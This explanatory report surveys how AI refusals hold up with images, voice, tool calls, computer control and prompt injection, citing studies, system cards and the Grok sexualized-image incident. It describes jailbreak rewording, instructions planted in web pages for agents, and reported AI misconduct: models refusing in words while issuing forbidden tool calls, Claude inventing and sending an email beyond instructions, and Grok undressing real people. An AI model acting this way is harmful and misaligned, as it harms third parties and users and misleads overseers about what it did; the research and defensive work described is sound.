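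OpenAI also reports that GPT-4V reached its target of refusing 100% of a set of harmful requests shown as screenshots. That result reflects both the model and its surrounding safeguards, one of which extracts text from uploaded images and runs it through the same kind of filter that checks typed messages. The 97.2% figure is therefore better evidence about training. However, OpenAI used picture substitution to make training examples as well as tests, so the figure may not apply to pictures that convey harm in other ways.

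Outside experts found that the model usually declined when a user named a well-known hate group, but sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures when it saw a picture of them without a name. The refusal seems to have been tied to particular words. The model may also have lacked knowledge, since less familiar names could get past the refusals in text too. OpenAI added refusals for some of these cases and acknowledged that it had not covered them all.

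Image input also required rules that a text chatbot had hardly needed. A user could now upload a stranger's photograph and ask who it was, or ask which of two people looked more dangerous. OpenAI trained the model to decline both kinds of question, and in its tests the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. The rule made the model less useful to blind testers, many of whom wanted to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI said it was working on a way to describe faces to them without naming anyone.

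### GPT-4o's voice mode

OpenAI repeated the approach with sound in 2024. It converted its existing text safety tests to speech, played the recordings to GPT-4o, and scored a transcript of each spoken answer. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. It avoided refusing harmless requests 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained in text had carried over to speech.

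The share of unsafe answers rose slightly, from 5% to 7%. A larger uncertainty is whether clean synthetic speech resembles real use. OpenAI noted that its recordings left out background noise, people talking over one another and much of the variety in how people speak. It tried 27 human voices from many countries and found that safety did not vary with the speaker. But it also saw anecdotal signs that the model was less safe when the audio was poor, noisy or echoing, or when someone interrupted its answer. OpenAI gave no failure rate for this problem and listed it among those for which its remedies were undeveloped or still in progress.

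Some risks had no counterpart in text, so written refusals could not have covered them. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI trained the model to use a few preset voices and added a separate program that monitors the output and cuts it off if the voice changes. In internal tests, the program caught every meaningful deviation, but it also ended some conversations unnecessarily, especially in languages other than English.

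A voice can also reveal who is speaking and invite guesses about them. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4o with the released one on several of these requests:

| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice | 83% | 98% |
| Answers permitted questions, such as who first said a famous line | 70% | 83% |
| Responds safely to questions about a speaker's traits, such as intelligence or accent | 60% | 84% |

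The improvement on permitted questions matters because a model could score perfectly on the first test by refusing everything. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions from March to June 2024, and OpenAI based several of its measurements on their findings. OpenAI also observed early users talking to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and said this needed longer study. Emotional dependence later became a central claim in the lawsuits over ChatGPT.

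### Tests from 2026

Recent tests with images show larger safety losses than OpenAI found with speech. *MMAligner* (2026) compares how often models refuse harmful requests in text alone and equivalent requests that include a picture. Across four open models, the average refusal rate fell from about 58% to 26% when pictures were included. The rate also fell in two closed models, from 83% to 57% in one and from 69% to 47% in the other. Two of the open models had little safety training to carry over, since they refused fewer than half of the requests even in text. With pictures, they refused fewer than 5%.

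*MMAligner* attributes the drop to the safety mechanism, not to the model's perception. It rejects the explanation that a picture makes a request vaguer, which could cause a model to miss the harm without any failure in its safety training.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) kept the harmful request in words and changed only the accompanying image. Its results seem at first to contradict the earlier ones. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time whether the image was harmful, blank or absent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 91% to 77% when a harmful image accompanied the request, while Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image than with none.

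The two studies are consistent if refusals depend mainly on the words, so that models refuse less reliably when a picture conveys part of the harmful meaning. This would also explain why GPT-4o did so well with speech, since a synthetic voice reads every word of the original request. Another result in the second study supports this explanation. When a harmless question came with a picture, most models seldom refused, even if the picture was harmful, but they refused more often if the picture contained readable text.

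### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok answers questions on its own app and website, and through a public account on X, the social network xAI owned at the time. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that X introduced an "edit image" button in late December 2025 that let users alter pictures on the platform. Users could also reply to someone's photograph and tell Grok how to change it. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The people targeted included celebrities and ordinary users.

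Use of Grok surged on 31 December, when xAI's head, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine. The newspaper used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the total were sexualized images of women.

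The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made a higher estimate of about three million, including images of men and children. It found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, and estimated from this that there were more than 23,000 in total. The group did not look at the requests behind the images, so its figures mix altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok made from text alone, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. The number of real people affected is therefore uncertain, though clearly large.

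X first responded by warning its users. On 3 January its safety team said it would remove illegal material and suspend users who requested it, but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On 8 January X limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images.

On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing, for any user, paying or not. X said it had also blocked users from generating such images on X in countries where they are illegal (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits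 did not apply to Grok's app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

### Missing training or a product decision

The Grok account posted in early January that it had "identified lapses in safeguards". This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can generate such a sentence without information about how its developer trained it. Grok's behaviour cannot show whether xAI left these requests out of the safety training or deliberately taught the model to grant them.

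A simple coverage gap is less likely here because users typed what they wanted done to the photograph. The harmful part of the request was therefore in words, where refusals were most dependable in the 2026 tests. But those tests involved models that describe pictures, and an image editor may be a separate system that does not refuse requests. In that case, the developer would have to train the chatbot to refuse harmful requests instead of passing them on, or put a filter between the two.

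In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" designed to produce adult content, according to TechSpot. The January restrictions depended on whether a user paid, which country they were in and which version of Grok they used. A refusal learned in training would normally apply in all of those settings, so the restrictions look like controls that xAI added around the model and could have added before launch.

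In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that Grok's safeguards were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Vergnolle, who has studied X's duties under EU law, cites internal documents reportedly showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X had also published three annual reports on its platform's risks without mentioning Grok, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The article is an opinion piece, and some of the allegations it repeats come from undecided lawsuits. Even so, the available evidence points more to a product decision than to safety training that unexpectedly failed to carry over to new capabilities.

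OpenAI's two releases also had gaps, but the company looked for them while access was still limited. It reused requests that its models already refused in text, so it could measure how much less safe they were in each new format and check whether its fixes worked. With Grok, journalists and campaigners counted the harmful images after they were public, when the people in the photographs had already been harmed. Existing methods would have been enough to test for this earlier, because the requests that caused the damage were short and predictable.

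### What the authorities did

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X, which it could fine up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Among other things, Ofcom is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, as British law requires. California's attorney general began an investigation on the day X announced its wider restrictions, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

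The British law covers X better than it covers the standalone Grok service. Ofcom (2026) said in a February update that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. The law generally covers images made by a chatbot only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with one another through the service. The UK's privacy regulator opened a separate investigation into X and xAI, partly to examine whether they built in safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

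Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that Ofcom announced its own tests of Grok on X for February and March. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and began deciding whether X had broken the law. The same article cites Reuters findings that Grok was still making sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

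Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers must have adequate technical safeguards before they place a system on the EU market (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it could have enforced its existing rules more vigorously. The Commission's investigation of X under those rules was still open when the ban took effect.

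## Tool calls and control of a computer

When a chatbot answers a harmful request in text, a person still has to act on the answer. A model connected to other software can carry out the request itself, for example by sending an email, moving money or opening a medical file. Since 2024, researchers have found models that decline a request in conversation but carry it out when given the tools. In these tests the harmful request comes from the user. Instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or file are a separate problem.

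### How a tool call works

A language model only writes text, so a developer who wants it to act must build a program around it. The program gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the details it needs, such as an account number and an amount for a bank transfer. The model can respond to a request with ordinary words, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured command that names a tool and fills in the details. The program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next reply or command. An agent repeats this cycle until it finishes the task or the program stops it.

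Control of a computer works in much the same way. The commands are clicks and keystrokes, and the result is a new screenshot or a written description of the page.

In an ordinary chat, a written refusal is enough to deny the user's request, but it doesn't by itself stop a tool call, because the program that carries out the calls runs any valid command it receives. In an example from *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Google's Gemma 3 to fetch a patient's full record quietly, without submitting an access request. Gemma wrote that it could not do this and that unauthorized access violates privacy. The same reply contained a command to fetch a patient's record, including protected health information, using a patient number the model had made up.

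Safety training has mostly rewarded models for what they write to the user, so it can teach a model to write a refusal without reliably teaching it not to issue the command.

### Browser agents in 2024

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with web-browsing agents built on the same models. It first appeared in October 2024 as *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, and all the models it tested are now old. The researchers wrote 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version and a browser version. In one task, the chat version asked for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version told the agent to write such an email to a particular address. Most browser tasks took place on imitation websites, and the researchers counted attempts at harm whether or not they succeeded.

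Without a jailbreak, OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The agent based on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67%, but those based on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%. Those two models also showed the smallest drop in their tendency to refuse, so giving a model a browser did not always make it much less likely to refuse. When the researchers reworded the requests to get around refusals, Claude 3 Opus attempted 40% and GPT-4o attempted 98%.

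Kumar and colleagues also tested tools and long context separately as possible causes of the weaker refusals. When models had tools such as email but no browser, their refusals were about as strong as in chat. The researchers took this as a sign that developers had already done some safety training with tools. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before a chat request also made little difference, except to Google's Gemini 1.5. A browser agent combines tools with long descriptions of web pages and a record of its earlier actions. Kumar and colleagues suspect, based on the models' behaviour, that safety training had not covered this combination, or many of the harmful things a browser makes possible.

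The repeated steps may explain part of the gap. In some runs the agent apologized and declined several times, then took the action anyway, because the program kept prompting it for a next step. If a model had a 90% chance of declining at each of ten independent steps, it would still act at least once in 65% of runs. Real steps are not independent, but the example shows how an agent could do worse than a chatbot even if it were just as likely to refuse at each step.

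*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang et al., 2025) also points to the program around the model. It identifies three features that weaken refusals: placing the user's request among the developer's standing instructions, generating actions over several steps, and feeding the model a running record of pages and actions. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Chiang and colleagues' agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, while the underlying model on its own refused them all. Chiang and colleagues warn that tests on imitation websites can mislead. In *SafeArena*, another test of web agents, GPT-4o completed over a third of the malicious tasks.

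Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), at Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, built *AgentHarm*, a broader test that does not depend on a browser. They wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and expanded them into 440 variants. To earn a full score, a model must use two to eight simulated tools in a sensible order, so an agent that agrees to help but does the task badly scores lower. Hadeliya and colleagues later used the test with padded inputs. Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% without a jailbreak, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security*. Andriushchenko and colleagues say such results may mean that safety training does not fully transfer to agents. AgentHarm has no matching chat version, so a model may also score high because it rarely refuses in any setting.

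### Refusing in words while acting

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for runs in which a model's words and actions disagreed. In February 2026 they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and three models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7). Each model acted as an assistant in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, using simulated tools that returned made-up records. For each field they wrote seven harmful scenarios, five of which used jailbreak techniques, and two scenarios that asked only for permitted data.

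The experiment also varied the standing instructions. A neutral version told the model to use its tools to help. A safety version told it to check that each action was authorized and to explain itself if it could not comply. A third version urged it to use tools freely. With repeats and other variations, the experiment produced 17,420 usable runs. It used fixed rules to identify forbidden commands and searched the model's final message for typical phrases to identify refusals.

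Even with the safety instructions, the model issued a forbidden command and then refused in its final message in 219 of roughly 4,500 harmful runs, or about 5%. All six models did this at least once, and nearly half of the cases came from the legal scenarios.

Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because the tool call comes before the final message. A model may have looked up a record, recognized that it was confidential and declined to pass it on. The count also excludes any run in which the final message revealed personal data. A refusal after the tool call can still limit the damage from a database search, but it cannot undo a payment.

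Models more often made a forbidden call and also revealed the data. With the safety instructions, this happened in 1% of Claude's harmful runs, 19% of GPT-5.2's and 33% of Grok's. Runs in which a model refuses but makes the call anyway are therefore a small part of the problem, but they are the part that a monitor looking only for refusals would miss. When the instructions urged GPT-5.2 to use tools, it made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in words.

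The standing instructions made a large difference. Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of harmful runs with neutral instructions and 95% with the safety version. The rate rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 21% to 38% for DeepSeek. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to using tools less, since it made no call in 74% of the neutral runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. But that comparison understates how well a model that often refuses performs, because it excludes every run in which the model properly declined without making a call.

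With neutral instructions, blocking forbidden commands outside the model reduced the share of runs that revealed personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It did not noticeably reduce the number of forbidden calls the models attempted. In one run, Claude recognized a jailbreak and wrote that it should follow good security practice. It then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would deal with any lack of permission. The block stopped it, but the same reasoning would be dangerous in a system without one.

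### Requests refused in chat and carried out with tools

Cartagena and Teixeira compared words and actions within the same run, so their results do not show how a model would have answered without tools. Gupta and colleagues compared responses with and without tools in October 2026. They wrote 384 harmful and 384 harmless requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version without tools, a version with five tools for the field, and a version with the same tools and more insistent or jailbreak-style wording, which made 2,304 prompts in total.

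Fixed rules detected 20 types of forbidden action, such as asking for protected health data or skipping a required approval. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of each model's runs on harmless requests with tools, so false alarms can explain little of the result. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the written answers were refusals, and agreed with another Claude model on 97.4% of a sample.

The main measure is conditioned divergence:

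conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat whose tool version is unsafe ÷ all requests refused in chat

Conditioned divergence counts only the requests that a model refused in chat, so a model that refuses little in chat does not get a worse score for that alone. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B had the highest score. It refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. With tools and ordinary wording, about 150 of those 289 led to an unsafe call, a conditioned divergence of 51.9%. A safety test in chat alone would have counted all 150 as safe refusals.

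The published figures also show that Qwen's chat answers were a poor guide to its actions. It made unsafe calls on about 209 of the 384 requests, so about 59 came from the 95 requests it had not refused in chat. That is a rate of 62%, compared with 52% for the requests it had refused. Llama 3.1's chat answers were a better guide. It made unsafe calls on about 48% of the requests it had accepted in chat and 23% of those it had refused.

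| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Conditioned divergence, all standing instructions | With neutral instructions | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

The figures in the table are for ordinary wording. More insistent wording raised Qwen's divergence to 66% and Mistral's to 35%, but did not raise it for the other three models. Model size did not reliably predict the results, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the much smaller Gemma and Command R. Command R's score was low partly because it often made no tool calls, even for harmless requests. It made calls on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with Llama's 83%. It made calls on only 11% of harmful requests,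 and every one of those calls was unsafe.

### Limits of the comparison

The chat and tool versions of a request had the same purpose but different wording. The tool versions named particular tools for the model to use, while the chat versions never mentioned tools. Either the tools or the more direct wording could have weakened the refusals. Gupta and colleagues call the failure intrinsic to the tool setting in one place, but elsewhere acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two causes. Sending the same words with and without tools would have been a cleaner test.

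Kumar and colleagues found that adding tools alone barely affected refusals, which is a reason to suspect that the gap comes from the wording or the wider setting. Cartagena and Teixeira compared prompts that named the tools with prompts that only described the goal. The difference had no significant effect on forbidden calls for five of their six models, so naming a tool is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

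The chat refusals are ambiguous too. A model without tools cannot fetch a student's file, so it may decline because it is unable to help. One Llama answer that the paper presents as a clean refusal reads, in full, "I can't fulfill that request." If some of the chat refusals meant that the model was unable to help, part of the measured divergence would come from the model gaining a new ability rather than from a failure of safety training.

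All five models are open because the researchers needed access to their internal workings, so the experiment included no leading closed model. The largest model tested has 70 billion parameters. The experiment ended when a model issued a command, and the command was not run. Claude's much better results in the February test suggest that Qwen's 52% is a poor estimate for the strongest models, but GPT-5.2's results in that test are a reason not to assume that closed models have solved the problem.

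### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause in the refusal direction, the internal shift that often accompanies a refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found such a direction in a range of open chat models and showed that disabling it stopped them from refusing. The paper cautions that the direction might represent something else, such as danger.

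To find the direction in each of their models, the researchers compared its internal activity on harmful and harmless chat requests just before it answered. They then measured the signal along that direction when tools were available. It was weaker in four of the five models, with no significant change in Llama. In all five, unsafe calls were more likely when the signal was weaker. Given one run with an unsafe call and one without, the signal was weaker in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

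The weaker signal seems to explain only some of the unsafe calls. Restoring it to its level in the matching chat request prevented 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 34% of Command R's and 13% of Llama's. It prevented 90% of Gemma's, though Gemma had made few to begin with. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call rather than a safer one. Of the calls that models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how carefully it acts.

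Strengthening the signal further reduced harmless tool calls as well as unsafe ones. In Qwen, the largest increase that left its answers coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but also cut tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, removing nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless ones. Strengthening refusal directions had worked better in the study of images and video, where researchers first corrected for the other effects of a new kind of input. A similar correction might help with tools, but Gupta and colleagues did not find an adjustment that blocked nearly all unsafe calls without disrupting ordinary work.

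The researchers also may not have measured refusal in every model. Removing a refusal direction should make a model refuse less, but removing the directions found in Qwen and Gemma made those models refuse more. Only Command R's direction passed a check from the 2024 method that removing the direction leaves answers to harmless requests largely unchanged. The results are therefore better evidence that something relevant to safety weakens in tool settings than that this one signal controls it.

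Cartagena and Teixeira suggested that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training mainly affects the choice of words. In Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was similar in chat and with tools, which suggests a shared signal that is weaker when tools are present. In Llama and Command R, the direction differed considerably between the two settings, so the idea of separate processes may fit some models better than others.

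### Claude in a graphical interface

Anthropic ran a small set of exploratory tests on Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model, and described them in the model's February 2026 system card. Another AI model tried to get Opus 4.6 to misbehave while Opus 4.6 operated an isolated computer through a graphical interface, the windows and buttons that people use. The computer had ordinary programs such as a word processor and a spreadsheet.

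When using a computer through a graphical user interface (GUI), Opus 4.6 assisted with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer when it only exchanged text. In one case it filled a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. In another it worked on the accounts of what appeared to be a violent criminal gang. Anthropic concluded that its "standard alignment training measures are likely less effective in GUI settings". The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results, so the weakness existed before anyone tested for it this way.

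This conclusion is valuable because it comes from the company that trained the model, but Anthropic gives no failure rate for these tests and does not say which examples were missing. In the spreadsheet case, the harmful output was still text, and the model only had to type it into a cell instead of a chat reply. The risk of an irreversible action therefore cannot explain the difference.

In a separate and larger test, Opus 4.6 was given 112 harmful computer tasks, such as collecting data on people without permission. Without safeguards outside the model, it refused 88.3% of the time. It also refused 99.3% of 150 malicious coding requests, but the interface may not account for the difference because the requests were different too.

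Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes exceeded its instructions while carrying out harmless requests. When it had to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote one from invented information and sent it. Changes to the standing instructions reduced such behaviour in coding but not in graphical interfaces, where the model overstepped even when the instructions actively discouraged it.

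Later results show an uneven improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports results on 112 tasks covering the same three areas of risk:

| Model | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.82% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.75% |

Opus 4.8 refused less often than the 88.3% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6, although changes to the test between system cards could explain some of the difference. Opus 5 did better than either. It improved on Opus 4.8 mainly on tasks that involved gathering information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents. The test has no matching chat version, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 6% is due to the interface. The test also uses direct requests, so a high score does not rule out the subtler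 misuse found in the exploratory tests.

### Training agents to refuse actions

If safety training has concentrated on words, an obvious remedy is to train on actions as well. Cartagena and Teixeira propose reinforcement learning in which raters judge the commands an agent issues over a whole task, along with what it writes. Raters would need specialist knowledge to judge many of these commands, for example in medicine or finance. The benchmark's fixed rules already identify forbidden commands, so they could automate some of the scoring. Cartagena and Teixeira have not tested this proposal, and they describe its feasibility at scale as an open question.

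Some material for such training exists, including ToolSafety, a collection of 14,290 examples of direct, indirect and multi-step tool use that Cartagena and Teixeira mention. Anthropic has tried a simpler approach, adding tools to existing safety examples without having the model use them. This makes the examples look more like an agent's input but does not show the model a harmful action and a better alternative.

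Scoring actions could also teach a model not to use its tools, since a model that never used them would earn the full reward for avoiding forbidden commands. When the instructions in the February test urged DeepSeek to use tools, it made about half as many calls of every kind. Its share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, but among runs in which it used tools, that share rose only from 14% to 22%.

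Training therefore needs to include harmless tasks that resemble the harmful ones, and to reward the model for completing them. Anthropic already tests its coding agent, Claude Code, on both harmful and harmless tasks. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests, compared with 89.00% for Opus 5. But it helped with only 91.55% of permitted requests that were harmless or sensitive, while Opus 5 helped with 99.82%.

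Standing instructions can make up for some missing training. Opus 4.6 refused 83.2% of malicious requests in Claude Code without extra instructions. With Claude Code's own instructions and a reminder to consider whether each file was malicious, it refused 99.6% and also helped with a slightly larger share of permitted requests. Other agents built on the same model lack that protection unless their developers add similar instructions.

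Commands that each look acceptable can also cause harm in combination. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work by Li and colleagues in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Rules that check one command at a time would miss these sequences, and a model trained on such rules could learn to avoid forbidden commands while still completing the harmful task.

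## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent that browses the web or opens a user's email reads text from strangers. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a page, file or message so that an agent reading it will obey them. Unlike in the tests of tool calls, the user has asked for something harmless, and the unwanted request comes from a third party. OpenAI and Anthropic both trained their models against prompt injection before releasing browsing agents, but the early versions still failed often in tests.

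### A stranger's text among the user's instructions

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to find the best kettle for under $40. The agent opens several product pages, and the program around the model adds each page's text to the model's input. One page includes an instruction for AI assistants to choose that kettle. The agent should treat the instruction as part of the page, and perhaps as a reason to distrust the seller, and keep comparing kettles. If it obeys, the user gets a worse kettle and may never learn why. The same mistake does more harm when the agent is logged in to the user's email or bank.

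The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any web page it reads as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part came from, but the model has to learn to give the parts different weight. In chat, nearly every instruction came from the developer or the user, who were both entitled to give it, so a model trained on chat had little need to learn to check the source.

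Learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this problem, because forwarding an email is harmless when the user wants it done. A model also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because people ask agents to follow installation guides, fill in forms and do what a colleague's email requests.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, published by OpenAI researchers in April 2024, proposed a general remedy that ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any text that arrives through tools. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on generated examples in which lower-ranked instructions were either compatible or in conflict with higher-ranked ones. The model learned to follow the compatible instructions and ignore the conflicting ones, and it became more resistant even to kinds of attack that its training had not included.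 OpenAI later built a similar ranking into its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, under which text from tools has no authority by default.

Developers still use the ranking, but they have added training aimed at agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes tests of whether the model prioritizes standing instructions over a user's, and separate training against prompt injection. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognizing instructions planted in simulated web pages and refusing to follow them.

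Anthropic also keeps a growing library of attacks found by automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use, according to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. When a new attack works on a current model, the company adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and safeguards. Detectors called probes scan what the agent reads and warn the model about suspicious text. A separate classifier compares each planned action with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match.

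A model trained to disregard suspicious text may also fail to tell the user about it. In simulated tests, early versions of Claude Opus 4.5 twice left out important information they had found, including a fictional note about how to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic concluded that its measures against prompt injection best explained both omissions.

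### Anthropic's browser agent, from pilot to general release

In August 2025 Anthropic offered 1,000 subscribers a browser extension that let Claude read pages, click and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports a test with 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. On four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

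Anthropic ran these tests in a mode that let Claude take most steps without approval, which was not the recommended setting. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, still called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without fully reliable protection.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's later browser tests, along with the pilot.

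| Published | Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With the newest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | 389 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.5 | 5.06% | 0.40% |
| February 2026 | Same | Opus 4.6 | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| February 2026 | Same | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.29% | 0.08% |
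| July 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Same | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |

Only results from the same test are comparable. In the February test, Opus 4.6 was about ten times as resistant as Opus 4.5. Anthropic had replaced the test by July, so the much higher attack success rate for Opus 4.8 does not mean that Claude had become weaker. Professional testers supplied the new attacks, and Anthropic chose environments in which the model always saw them. The November figures left out attacks that the model never encountered. The July figures also come from models that reasoned before acting, while the February figures come from the standard mode.

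The share of successful attempts can make an agent look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. Without added safeguards, at least one of ten attempts worked in 81 of the 129 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and in 11 on Opus 5. An attacker also does not need to pick a victim, since one planted page can affect every agent that reads it.

The July results for Opus 4.8 show how much safeguards outside the model can help. Without them, the model followed planted instructions in nearly a third of attempts, but with the probes and the action classifier, only about one attempt in 1,300 succeeded. Opus 5 was more resistant even without these safeguards, which is stronger evidence that training had begun to cover the problem.

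### Different results in different settings

Anthropic also tested its models in coding and in control of a computer through a graphical interface. It used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that improves by trial and error. These are the July 2026 rates for models that reasoned before acting and had no added safeguards:

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
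| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

The attacks differed between settings, so a higher rate in the browser column may only mean that those attacks were better. But the same browser attacks succeeded about thirty times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, even though Mythos 5 did slightly better in computer use. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. That result came from other settings and was a poor guide to the model's behavior in a browser.

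Opus 4.6 had shown a similar difference between settings in February. VentureBeat reported that no attack on it succeeded in coding, even with 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. The weakness Anthropic found in graphical interfaces when users made harmful requests may therefore extend to instructions from third parties.

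### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, a month before Anthropic's pilot. OpenAI reported how often the model resisted planted instructions, so the failure rates in the table are 100% minus those figures. The table also includes Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, in the version based on the o3 model.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 0.5% | Not reported |
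| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 5% | 11% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 22% | 20% |
| Theft of data the agent would first have to fetch, visual browser | 33% | 25% |

The newer agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse at protecting data. OpenAI used synthetic cases for the text browser and based the visual ones on what human testers had found, so the gap in scores may reflect harder attacks as well as the change from text to images. The figures cover the model without the product's other protections, which included filters, restricted network access and requests for the user's confirmation. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not steal data from it.

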